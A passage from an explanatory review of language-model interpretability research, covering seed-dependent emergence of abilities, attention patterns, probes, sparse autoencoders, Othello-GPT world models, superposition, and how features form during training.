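| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar, but the suppressed models still scored 0.67, well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar is therefore too strong for the test as a whole. The suppressed models evidently learned a good deal of grammar another way, and the researchers acknowledge that models eventually find alternatives for some abilities. The penalty used to suppress the pattern may also have removed information useful for more than grammar. Among normally trained models, those with a stronger attention pattern were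 not better at language, so the pattern alone is a poor guide to which run will do best.

Stopping the suppression after 3,000 steps slightly improved the model, though the advantage faded with longer training. With prolonged suppression, the pattern never made its usual jump, even after the penalty ended. The worst results came from lifting the penalty at around 6,000 steps, while the model was switching to an alternative strategy. The same change can thus help or harm a model depending on its timing, which makes the outcome harder to predict from the training settings alone.

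### Fifty Pythia runs

Because three seeds are too few to show how much runs vary, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) trained the five smallest Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, making ten runs per size with the originals. The seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data.

Average scores on multiple-choice tests were similar across seeds, and models began to give better-than-random answers at about the same point, around step 1,000. Only two of the fifty runs were clear outliers. Both used models with 410 million parameters and had spikes in their loss.

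The individual answers varied much more. Agreement between runs settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement on a test were 25 per cent, two runs would give the same answer to about 63 per cent of the questions.

### Two clusters of runs

An average over several tests can also hide an ability that some runs have and others lack. Zhao, Qin and colleagues looked for such cases in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025) by training small transformers hundreds of times at each size. They retitled a 2026 version of the study *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

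In one task, the networks trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 copies at each size. At many sizes, the copies fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low, with few in between. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size, while the average over all copies rose more smoothly. The share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs mostly increased gradually.

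Suppose a successful run scores 95 per cent, a failed run scores 5 per cent, and the chance of success rises steadily with model size. If two laboratories each train one model per size, either could see an apparent jump from 5 to 95 per cent between one size and the next.

| Parameters | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% | 14% | 5% | 5% |
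| 200 million | 20% | 23% | 5% | 95% |
| 400 million | 40% | 41% | 5% | 5% |
| 800 million | 70% | 68% | 95% | 95% |
| 1.6 billion | 90% | 86% | 95% | 95% |

Laboratory A would report that the ability emerges suddenly between 400 and 800 million parameters, and Laboratory B would report that it appears, vanishes and returns, but nothing special happens at any of these sizes. The average score of 41 per cent at 400 million parameters is also misleading, because no model of that size scores close to it. Each run at that size has a 60 per cent chance of failing, so three runs would all fail 22 per cent of the time (0.6³), and the ability would then seem unattainable at that size.

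In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy improved steadily with network size for some seeds and jumped sharply for others. Average accuracy also fell over part of the range as the networks got wider, then recovered. Successful runs kept improving throughout, so the decline came from a lower chance of success, which the average alone would not show.

Chance does not account for every sudden change in these experiments. In the addition task, no two-layer network could handle the longer numbers, but some three-layer networks did so very well. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the task requires a minimum capacity, below which more runs would not help.

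### Two clusters in language tasks

The same study includes tests closer to ordinary language. In one, networks learned to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The practice questions fitted both this rule and the correct one, so only the final test could tell them apart. Most networks with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70 per cent. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

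When the researchers instead varied the share of training sentences that favoured the correct rule, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent once that share reached 10 per cent. Averaging over seeds therefore does not always smooth out a jump.

For the MMLU exam questions, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news and practice questions. They repeated this up to 80 times with different random weights. The MMLU results again formed clusters, while the losses on the training text formed a smooth distribution with one peak. However, these copies shared most of their pretrained weights and were trained on the type of question in the test, so the results cannot show how much complete pretraining runs would differ.

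### Attention patterns and the moment of emergence

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, published in June 2026, Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues used the ten Pythia runs at each of the five sizes to find out when an ability appears and what changes inside the model. They chose four simple tasks:

- repeating a string of numbers
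- completing a word that appeared earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- working out that, if Mary and John are together and John gives something away, the recipient is Mary

An ability counted as present on a task once the correct token was the model's most probable next token. Some of the smallest models never learned to repeat the numbers, while all those with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Models of the same size varied widely in when they learned, though larger models usually learned sooner. Even the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

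They then used activation patching to test whether attention was what the model had been missing. They ran the same text through the first checkpoint that had the ability and the one just before it. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced one head's attention weights with those from the later checkpoint and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. This changed only which positions the head drew information from. The information at those positions and all the model's parameters still came from the earlier checkpoint.

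After repeating this for every head, the researchers patched the most influential ones together. Patching 16 heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, so the earlier checkpoint showed an ability that the model acquired only later in training. Patching fewer heads had less effect. In the number task, one of the important heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, much like the two heads of an induction circuit. In the task with Mary and John, a head that had attended strongly to "John" switched to "Mary".

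This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed the attention and saw the ability appear. It shows that the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information once its heads attended to it. But the borrowed attention weights came from the same text used in the test, and directing a head to "Mary" nearly gives the model the answer. The result therefore does not show that the earlier model had everything else it needed for a general skill.

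Most of the analysis also used a single text per task. When Baherwani and colleagues tried different texts for the number task, the ability appeared at a different time for each. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 important heads overlapped by an average of 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random sets. A model may therefore acquire what looks like one ability in several steps, and its average score over many questions could rise more gradually than its score on any single question.

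### Why larger models learn sooner

Nobody can specify the one correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani's group used artificial tasks to study what makes a pattern hard to learn. In one, the input was a row of 16 zeros and ones, and each digit of the output depended on three of the input digits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network learned which inputs mattered for one more output digit. As the loss dropped in the example the researchers examined most closely, two attention heads changed from spreading their attention evenly to concentrating it on the right positions.

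The networks could learn every version of the task with eight-digit inputs, but with 32 digits they made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one input digit or on all of them. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right positions from the start, the networks learned almost immediately, even in a version where they had otherwise made almost no progress. The same was true of a second task, in which each new cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row.

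*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) also finds a plateau followed by rapid improvement in a simpler problem, where one token in a sequence of 512 holds the relevant information. If attention is spread evenly at first, that token gets only 1/512 of it, or about 0.2 per cent, so training would plausibly improve the attention slowly at the start.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn sooner because they have more attention heads, each of which searches for useful patterns independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each head has a 2 per cent chance of finding a pattern in a given period. The probability that at least one of H heads finds it is then 1 − 0.98^H, or 15 per cent for 8 heads, 28 per cent for 16 and 73 per cent for 64. The ability would still appear at a random moment, but usually earlier in the larger model.

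Adding heads improved learning on both artificial tasks. When the researchers split a fixed total width among more heads, networks with 128 tiny heads still learned the task with zeros and ones, but performance on the task with neighbouring cells suffered because each head had too little capacity. Depth had mixed effects. Networks with eight or twelve layers failed to learn the task with zeros and ones, which a single-layer network could learn. Larger Pythia models differ from smaller ones in several ways, so the number of heads is a reasonable but unproven explanation for their faster learning.

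The random timing may be compatible with the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, in which neither the seed nor the size of the model matters much, because they measured the formation of induction heads, which happens very early. Baherwani's group also found that even small models learned to complete repeated words early. Timing varied more for abilities that appear later or need several attention patterns at once. Whether timing is predictable may therefore depend on the ability, and a good formula for one ability is weak evidence about the others.

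### Estimating the chance of an ability

If the random seed helps determine whether a model acquires an ability, forecasters can at most estimate the probability of that before training. Training only one small model per size gives a poor estimate. Even with 24 runs at a size where the true probability is 40 per cent, the estimate would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Developers can afford to repeat runs this many times for small models but not for the largest ones, so they would have to extrapolate this probability from smaller sizes. They would also need to know whether any of the small models had the minimum capacity for the task.

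Checkpoints could in principle give warning of a new ability during the run, since the attention pattern in BERT appeared before the model's grammar improved. However, Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers identified the important internal change after training and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. In the Pythia study, the attention patterns and the abilities appeared between the same two checkpoints, which would have left no time for a warning.

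None of these studies repeated the training of a frontier model. Baherwani and colleagues used models with fewer than one billion parameters and describe the effect on larger models and more advanced abilities as an open question. The largest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten models with seven billion parameters, whose checkpoints are not public. Frontier models probably learn simple abilities such as copying in every run, since all the Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters learned to repeat the numbers. Chance may matter more for abilities at the limit of what a model can learn, but testing this directly would require training several frontier models that differ only in their seeds.

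## Distributed representations in trained networks

Attention patterns determine which information a model moves between positions, while the activations encode that information. Barez and colleagues trace research on how trained networks encode information back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn a distributed representation without anyone specifying the activation patterns.

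Hinton's network learned facts about 24 people in two families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the relatives who fit. Each person entered the network as an arbitrary label, which passed through a layer of only six units. After training, some of these units responded to a person's nationality, and others to generation or branch of the family. The labels contained none of this information, but it helped the network predict the right relatives.

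In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained a simple network to predict which words occur near each other. The training gave each word a list of numbers, called a vector, and relations between words appeared as directions. In an invented example with two numbers per word, if "man" is (1, 1), "woman" is (1, 3) and "king" is (4, 1), then king − man + woman = (4, 3), the position of "queen". With real word vectors, the result is only close to "queen". Programs that search for the nearest word usually exclude the three starting words, because otherwise they often return "king" itself.

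### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

Activations come without labels, so researchers need ways to find out what they encode. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activations x by a table of weights W to get a score for each possible answer:

scores = W × x

If the probe gives the right answers for new inputs, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may never use it. A more powerful probe might itself compute the property from simpler information in the activations.

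An intervention tests whether a network uses the information encoded in its activations. Researchers change the activations to encode a different value of a property, then check whether the output changes as predicted.

Probes and most interventions require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead proposes a full inventory of features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable properties of the input. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

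x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that feature, which is zero or positive. In a common version, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. People or other language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A good reconstruction shows that a short list of features can approximate the activations, but researchers still need interventions to find out whether the model uses those features in its computation.

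### A board learned from moves alone

The best-known search for an internal "world model" uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input showed that the board has rows, that C4 is next to B4, or that discs have colours.

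One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

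Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 per cent or so for a network with random weights. The error rate for probes with a non-linear layer fell to 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer, compared with about 26 per cent for the random network.

Next, the researchers edited the internal board by adjusting the activations at the latest move until the probe's output for one chosen square changed to a different colour. They left the list of moves unchanged. Later layers partly undid a single edit by drawing on unedited information, so the researchers repeated the edit layer by layer. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed.

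Across 1,000 test cases, editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for these boards, so this is strong evidence that it uses its internal board to choose moves.

In the version trained on random games, the probability of a move depended mainly on the discs that made it legal. In the version trained on championship games, it also depended on many other discs, probably because expert players consider the whole board when choosing a move.

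### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The linear probes had failed because Li's group labelled the discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. These probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for probes using the black and white labels.

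Algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black if m and t are equal. A linear probe given only m and t would need numbers a, b and c that make am + bt + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, so c must be positive. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, so c must also be negative, and therefore no such numbers exist.

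A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the researchers may have looked for the wrong variable. The right variable also made editing much simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one direction to the activations at each layer:

new x = x + α × (the direction for "mine" on that square)

This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A similar edit that erased a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

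Other architectures also learn features of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar board features.

### A collection of local rules

A network can represent the board accurately without having learned the general rules of Othello. The 2024 study that described Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics" found evidence of many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule might be that if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, B4 counts as the opponent's. A rule like this is sometimes wrong, but many of them together could give the right board almost every time. A network that used them would also pass the test with the missing opening, because the same local patterns occur in all games.

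Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that Othello-GPT uses shortcuts. If the network computed the board before the legal moves, the complete board should appear at an earlier layer. But from about the 30th move, Othello-GPT often computed the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predicted moves in late positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the network probably combines several methods.

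The two descriptions are compatible. The probes and edits show that the network represents the board and uses that representation, while the bag of heuristics describes how it computes the representation. Whether the network follows general rules or a collection of local ones matters mainly for predicting its behavior. Someone who knew that it followed the general rules could predict its moves in any position, but if it uses local rules, its accuracy in common positions is weaker evidence of its accuracy in rare ones.

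### Places, dates and word associations

Researchers can compare a model's activations with the exact state of an Othello board after each move, but they have no such complete record for ordinary text. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2's activations, and called these the "basic ingredients of a world model".

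Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of the analysis with static word vectors, which are the same in every context. The vector for a name was the average of the vectors for its words. Barenholtz measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The static vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, while Llama-2 scored 0.88 to 0.91.

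Static vectors can do this because texts about neighbouring places share vocabulary about language, culture and weather, and texts about people of the same era also share vocabulary. Barenholtz found that the language models' advantage came mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered the places or people poorly. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which are also static but distinguish between people who share a name, matched a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on coordinates and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on years of death.

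These results mean that a successful probe is poor evidence for a model of the world unless it clearly outperforms word associations. They do not show that language models lack maps or timelines, and one could argue that the static vectors are themselves a crude map. Barenholtz's comparison does not cover interventions, so the case for world models depends mostly on those.

### Three features in two dimensions

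A probe finds one property at a time. Inspecting the units one by one would not produce a complete list of properties either, because a typical unit in a language model responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, a distributed code that represents more concepts than the network has units.

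Suppose a layer has two units but has to store three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are active, their directions add up. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

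| Active features | Activations | Totals for A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly, two active together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together only 0.7 per cent of the time. Leaving out C would avoid the interference but lose C whenever it occurred, 5 per cent of the time. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would occur together half the time, and sharing would be a poor choice.

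Random directions overlap less in larger layers. In Othello-GPT, where each position has 512 activations, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in this example. The network can therefore represent many more features than it has units, with little interference. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover the original directions from the mixed activations.

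### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested this method on a large commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. Many features responded to the same concept in different languages and in images. One, for example, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output, although the test used a strength that never occurs in normal use.

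The inventory of features is incomplete. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and the reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. About two-thirds of the entries in that dictionary were "dead", meaning they never became active in a large sample of text.

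A dictionary also depends on how researchers train it. Barez and colleagues list problems including duplicate features, features that split into narrower ones, and dictionaries that change with the random seed. If the features were the model's own building blocks, every run should find the same ones. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue that such research treats statistical artefacts as concrete realities. Interventions partly answer this objection, since a mere artefact would be unlikely to change the output in the way its label predicts. But they show only that a feature is useful for controlling the model's output, and another dictionary might provide equally useful features.

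### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features does not show how a model combines them. Lindsey's group traced this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model, by building a replacement model from 30 million features across all its layers. Unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the replacement approximates the computation between layers, so the researchers could calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones. They kept the original model's attention patterns and added a correction wherever the replacement differed from the original.

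In one example, Claude correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Someone could answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or remember that Dallas and Austin go together. The replacement model did both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", while a more direct path led from Dallas to Austin.

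Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a question about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the question still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so Claude must have a second step that works for more than one state.

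It is less clear how common such tidy steps are. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the inputs the researchers tried, and they published examples where it had worked. They say that even in those examples they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Krakauer and colleagues cite Anthropic's own remark that a faithful description apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". The remark fits their suspicion that language models do "more with more".

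### Unspoken concepts in newer models

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported similar swaps in newer Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts so that the direction would not depend on a single context. They then compared the activations with these directions to list the words that the model was more likely to produce.

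For the input "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", although the word appeared in neither the input nor the output. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

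The model seems to use the animal to work out the answer, because swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. If the "ant" direction already contained a little of the answer "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A single direction can also serve several purposes. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling their strength raised this to 101. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, possibly because the model represents small numbers differently.

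Another experiment shows that finding information in a model does not prove that the model uses it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged the "Spanish" direction for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had been on the list in every case, but the model used that direction only for some tasks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) also examines the difference between having a representation and using it, and finds that worked examples in the input can lead models to use one.

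The July study also helps in judging whether the activity that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained is important. Its word directions never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. But when the researchers split representations of intermediate concepts into a part made of word directions and a much larger remainder, swapping the first part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in only 28 per cent. Variance is therefore a poor measure of importance. The 35 per cent that a dictionary fails to explain could be mostly unimportant, or it could include something essential to a particular answer.

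### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

A network's representations can be real and useful without forming a consistent model of its subject. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) cites two studies by Keyon Vafa and colleagues of networks that predicted well but lacked such a model. In the first, from 2024, transformers were trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The next turn they predicted was almost always legal, but when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' routes, it included streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets.

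Vafa and colleagues tested coherence by comparing whole continuations. Two routes that end at the same junction, with the same destination, leave a driver with the same options, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. It should accept different continuations after routes that end at different junctions. Checking only the next turn can miss both kinds of mistake, because many junctions allow the same turns.

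This incoherence made the networks bad at handling detours. When 1 per cent of the streets were closed, their accuracy fell from nearly 100 to 67 per cent. Vafa's group also applied their tests to two networks trained on Othello. Both usually chose legal moves, but the one trained on random games did well on the tests and the one trained on championship games did badly. Random play leads to a wider range of positions, which may be why the network trained on it represented the board more coherently.

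In the second study, from 2025, networks learned to predict the paths of planets. When the researchers adapted them to the related task of predicting the forces on the planets, the predicted forces did not follow Newton's laws. This is not very surprising, because a network can extrapolate an orbit without calculating any forces, and the training did not reward it for calculating them.

Both studies show that nearly perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee a coherent model of what the tokens describe. But they used networks trained on a single kind of sequence, so they don't show how coherent a large language model's representations are. Text describes the same facts in many ways and for many purposes, which may encourage a more consistent representation. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, for example, finds that even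 models with fewer than one billion parameters can track entities in natural stories better than people do.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that gradient descent itself tends to produce disorderly representations, even when the output is perfect. They compared tiny networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull, by calculating a colour for every point. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly selected pictures they liked and bred new ones from them. Others learned to draw the same pictures by gradient descent.

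The two networks produced practically identical pictures but differed internally. In the Picbreeder skull network, changing a single weight could open the mouth and leave the rest of the picture intact. In the network trained by gradient descent, similar changes usually distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues call such representations fractured, because the network handles one idea in several disconnected places, and entangled, because ideas that should be independent affect one another.

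If large language models have similarly fractured representations, they might have trouble combining what they know in new ways, even if they score very well on tests. The evidence for this is still indirect. Representing the fact that mouths can open doesn't help a network that draws only one picture, whereas a language model has to handle the same concepts in many combinations. The model's representation of the Spanish passage does look somewhat fractured, since the model could treat the passage as French for one task and Spanish for another. But separate representations for writing a language and for talking about it could also be efficient.

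### Established codes, disputed coherence

Trained networks form distributed representations that nobody specified and use them to produce their answers. The best evidence is that researchers can change part of a representation and correctly predict how the output will change, both in Othello-GPT and in commercial language models. This supports the claim that language models organise themselves internally, and makes it implausible that memorised sequences alone explain their abilities as a whole.

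It is still unclear whether these representations form a coherent whole. Swapping one country for another can change several answers consistently, but many such swaps fail, and even very accurate networks can have contradictory maps. Researchers have also only partly met Krakauer and colleagues' demand for a shorter description. A few hundred features can approximate the activations for one token, but they come from a dictionary of millions that still leaves much unexplained. Researchers have come close to a complete account only in very small networks, such as the one that adds by rotation.

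## How representations form over the course of training

A feature found in a trained network may not have come from training, because some structure comes from the input or the architecture and is present before the first weight update. To find out what training adds, researchers apply the same methods to the trained network and to one with random weights, then compare the results.

### Features in an untrained network

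The best Othello probes made far more errors on an untrained network than on the trained one, so training must have produced most of what they detected. Probes for properties of single words are harder to interpret. An untrained language model gives each token its own random but fixed list of numbers, and a probe can memorise which lists belong to French cities. It would then succeed on "Paris" and "Lyon" even if the network had learned nothing about France, although it should fail on cities it was not trained on.

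Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, are more prone to misleading results. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the finished models, the same models before any training, and copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. Another language model then wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. The researchers scored each description by how well that language model could use it to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature.

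In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Both scored far above a control in which every token received new random numbers each time it appeared. In the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

A network with random weights can have features that are easy to describe because it processes the same token in much the same way each time. Suppose an activation is a sum of features, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, where d₁ is the direction for "cat". A layer that multiplies this by a random matrix W produces f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂). The direction for "cat" is now Wd₁, and an autoencoder can still find it.

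The features of the trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens activated them. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds only to "cat" and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four different tokens. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained networks but stayed low in the random networks, so most features there still responded to only one or a few tokens.

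A clear description of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the network learned it. Features that respond to the same concept in several languages are better evidence, because the tokens have little in common. Interventions that change an answer in the expected way are also better evidence, because a random network gives no sensible answers to change.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

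Comparing a finished network with a random one does not reveal when its features formed. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint would not help much, because each would have its own dictionary, and nobody could be sure which entries corresponded. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. It reads the activations that all the checkpoints produce for the same token and calculates a single list of feature strengths, f₁ to fₙ. From this list it reconstructs the activations at each checkpoint c:

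x̂(c) = b(c) + f₁d₁(c) + f₂d₂(c) + … + fₙdₙ(c)

Each feature has the same strengths at every checkpoint but a separate direction d(c) for each. Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty on each strength times the length of the direction. If a concept is missing from an early checkpoint, a long direction there would add to both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. A feature with lengths of 0, 0.1 and 1 at three checkpoints would have formed mostly between the second and the third.

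In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked this interpretation with linear probes. They found that the longer a feature's direction was at a checkpoint, the more accurately a probe could detect the feature there (the correlation between length and probe error was −0.87). However, the method gives each feature one pattern of strengths for the whole run, so a concept whose meaning shifted gradually might look like one feature fading while another grows.

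### Old and new features in Pythia

Ge and colleagues applied crosscoders to the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 32 checkpoints of each. Some features were present in the randomly initialized network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, and usually lasted for the rest of training.

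The loss had already fallen steeply before step 1,000, while the models were mainly learning how common each token is and how often one token follows another. Large numbers of new features appeared only after the loss came close to the lowest value that can be reached using these frequencies alone. The directions of existing features also changed so much around step 1,000 that the new directions were almost unrelated to the old ones.

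Simple features tended to come first. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that detect repeated patterns, as induction heads do, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, along with features that depend on the wider context. This is much later than Olsson's group saw induction heads form, so a model may learn the general mechanism long before it learns many of the specific related features.

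The order is only a tendency. When a language model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, the ratings correlated at 0.31 with when each feature peaked, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually. But late in training the checkpoints were almost 14,000 steps apart, so a sudden change would have looked the same as one that took several thousand steps.

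To connect features with abilities, Ge and colleagues tested the smaller model on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers" rather than "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" and others that detect where such phrases end. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few tens of features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens restored it. These experiments show that the model used the features, at least for simple grammar. The most important features changed over time, so the model kept changing how it did the task.

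### From word endings to grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked how Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about one billion parameters, learned the same kind of grammar. They chose a few checkpoints at which accuracy or activations had changed noticeably. Pythia's accuracy on verb agreement rose between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, from about 50 per cent (chance) to more than 90 per cent, and then levelled off.

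The researchers estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. They then calculated what share of the total effect fell at each checkpoint. The table shows some results for Pythia.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
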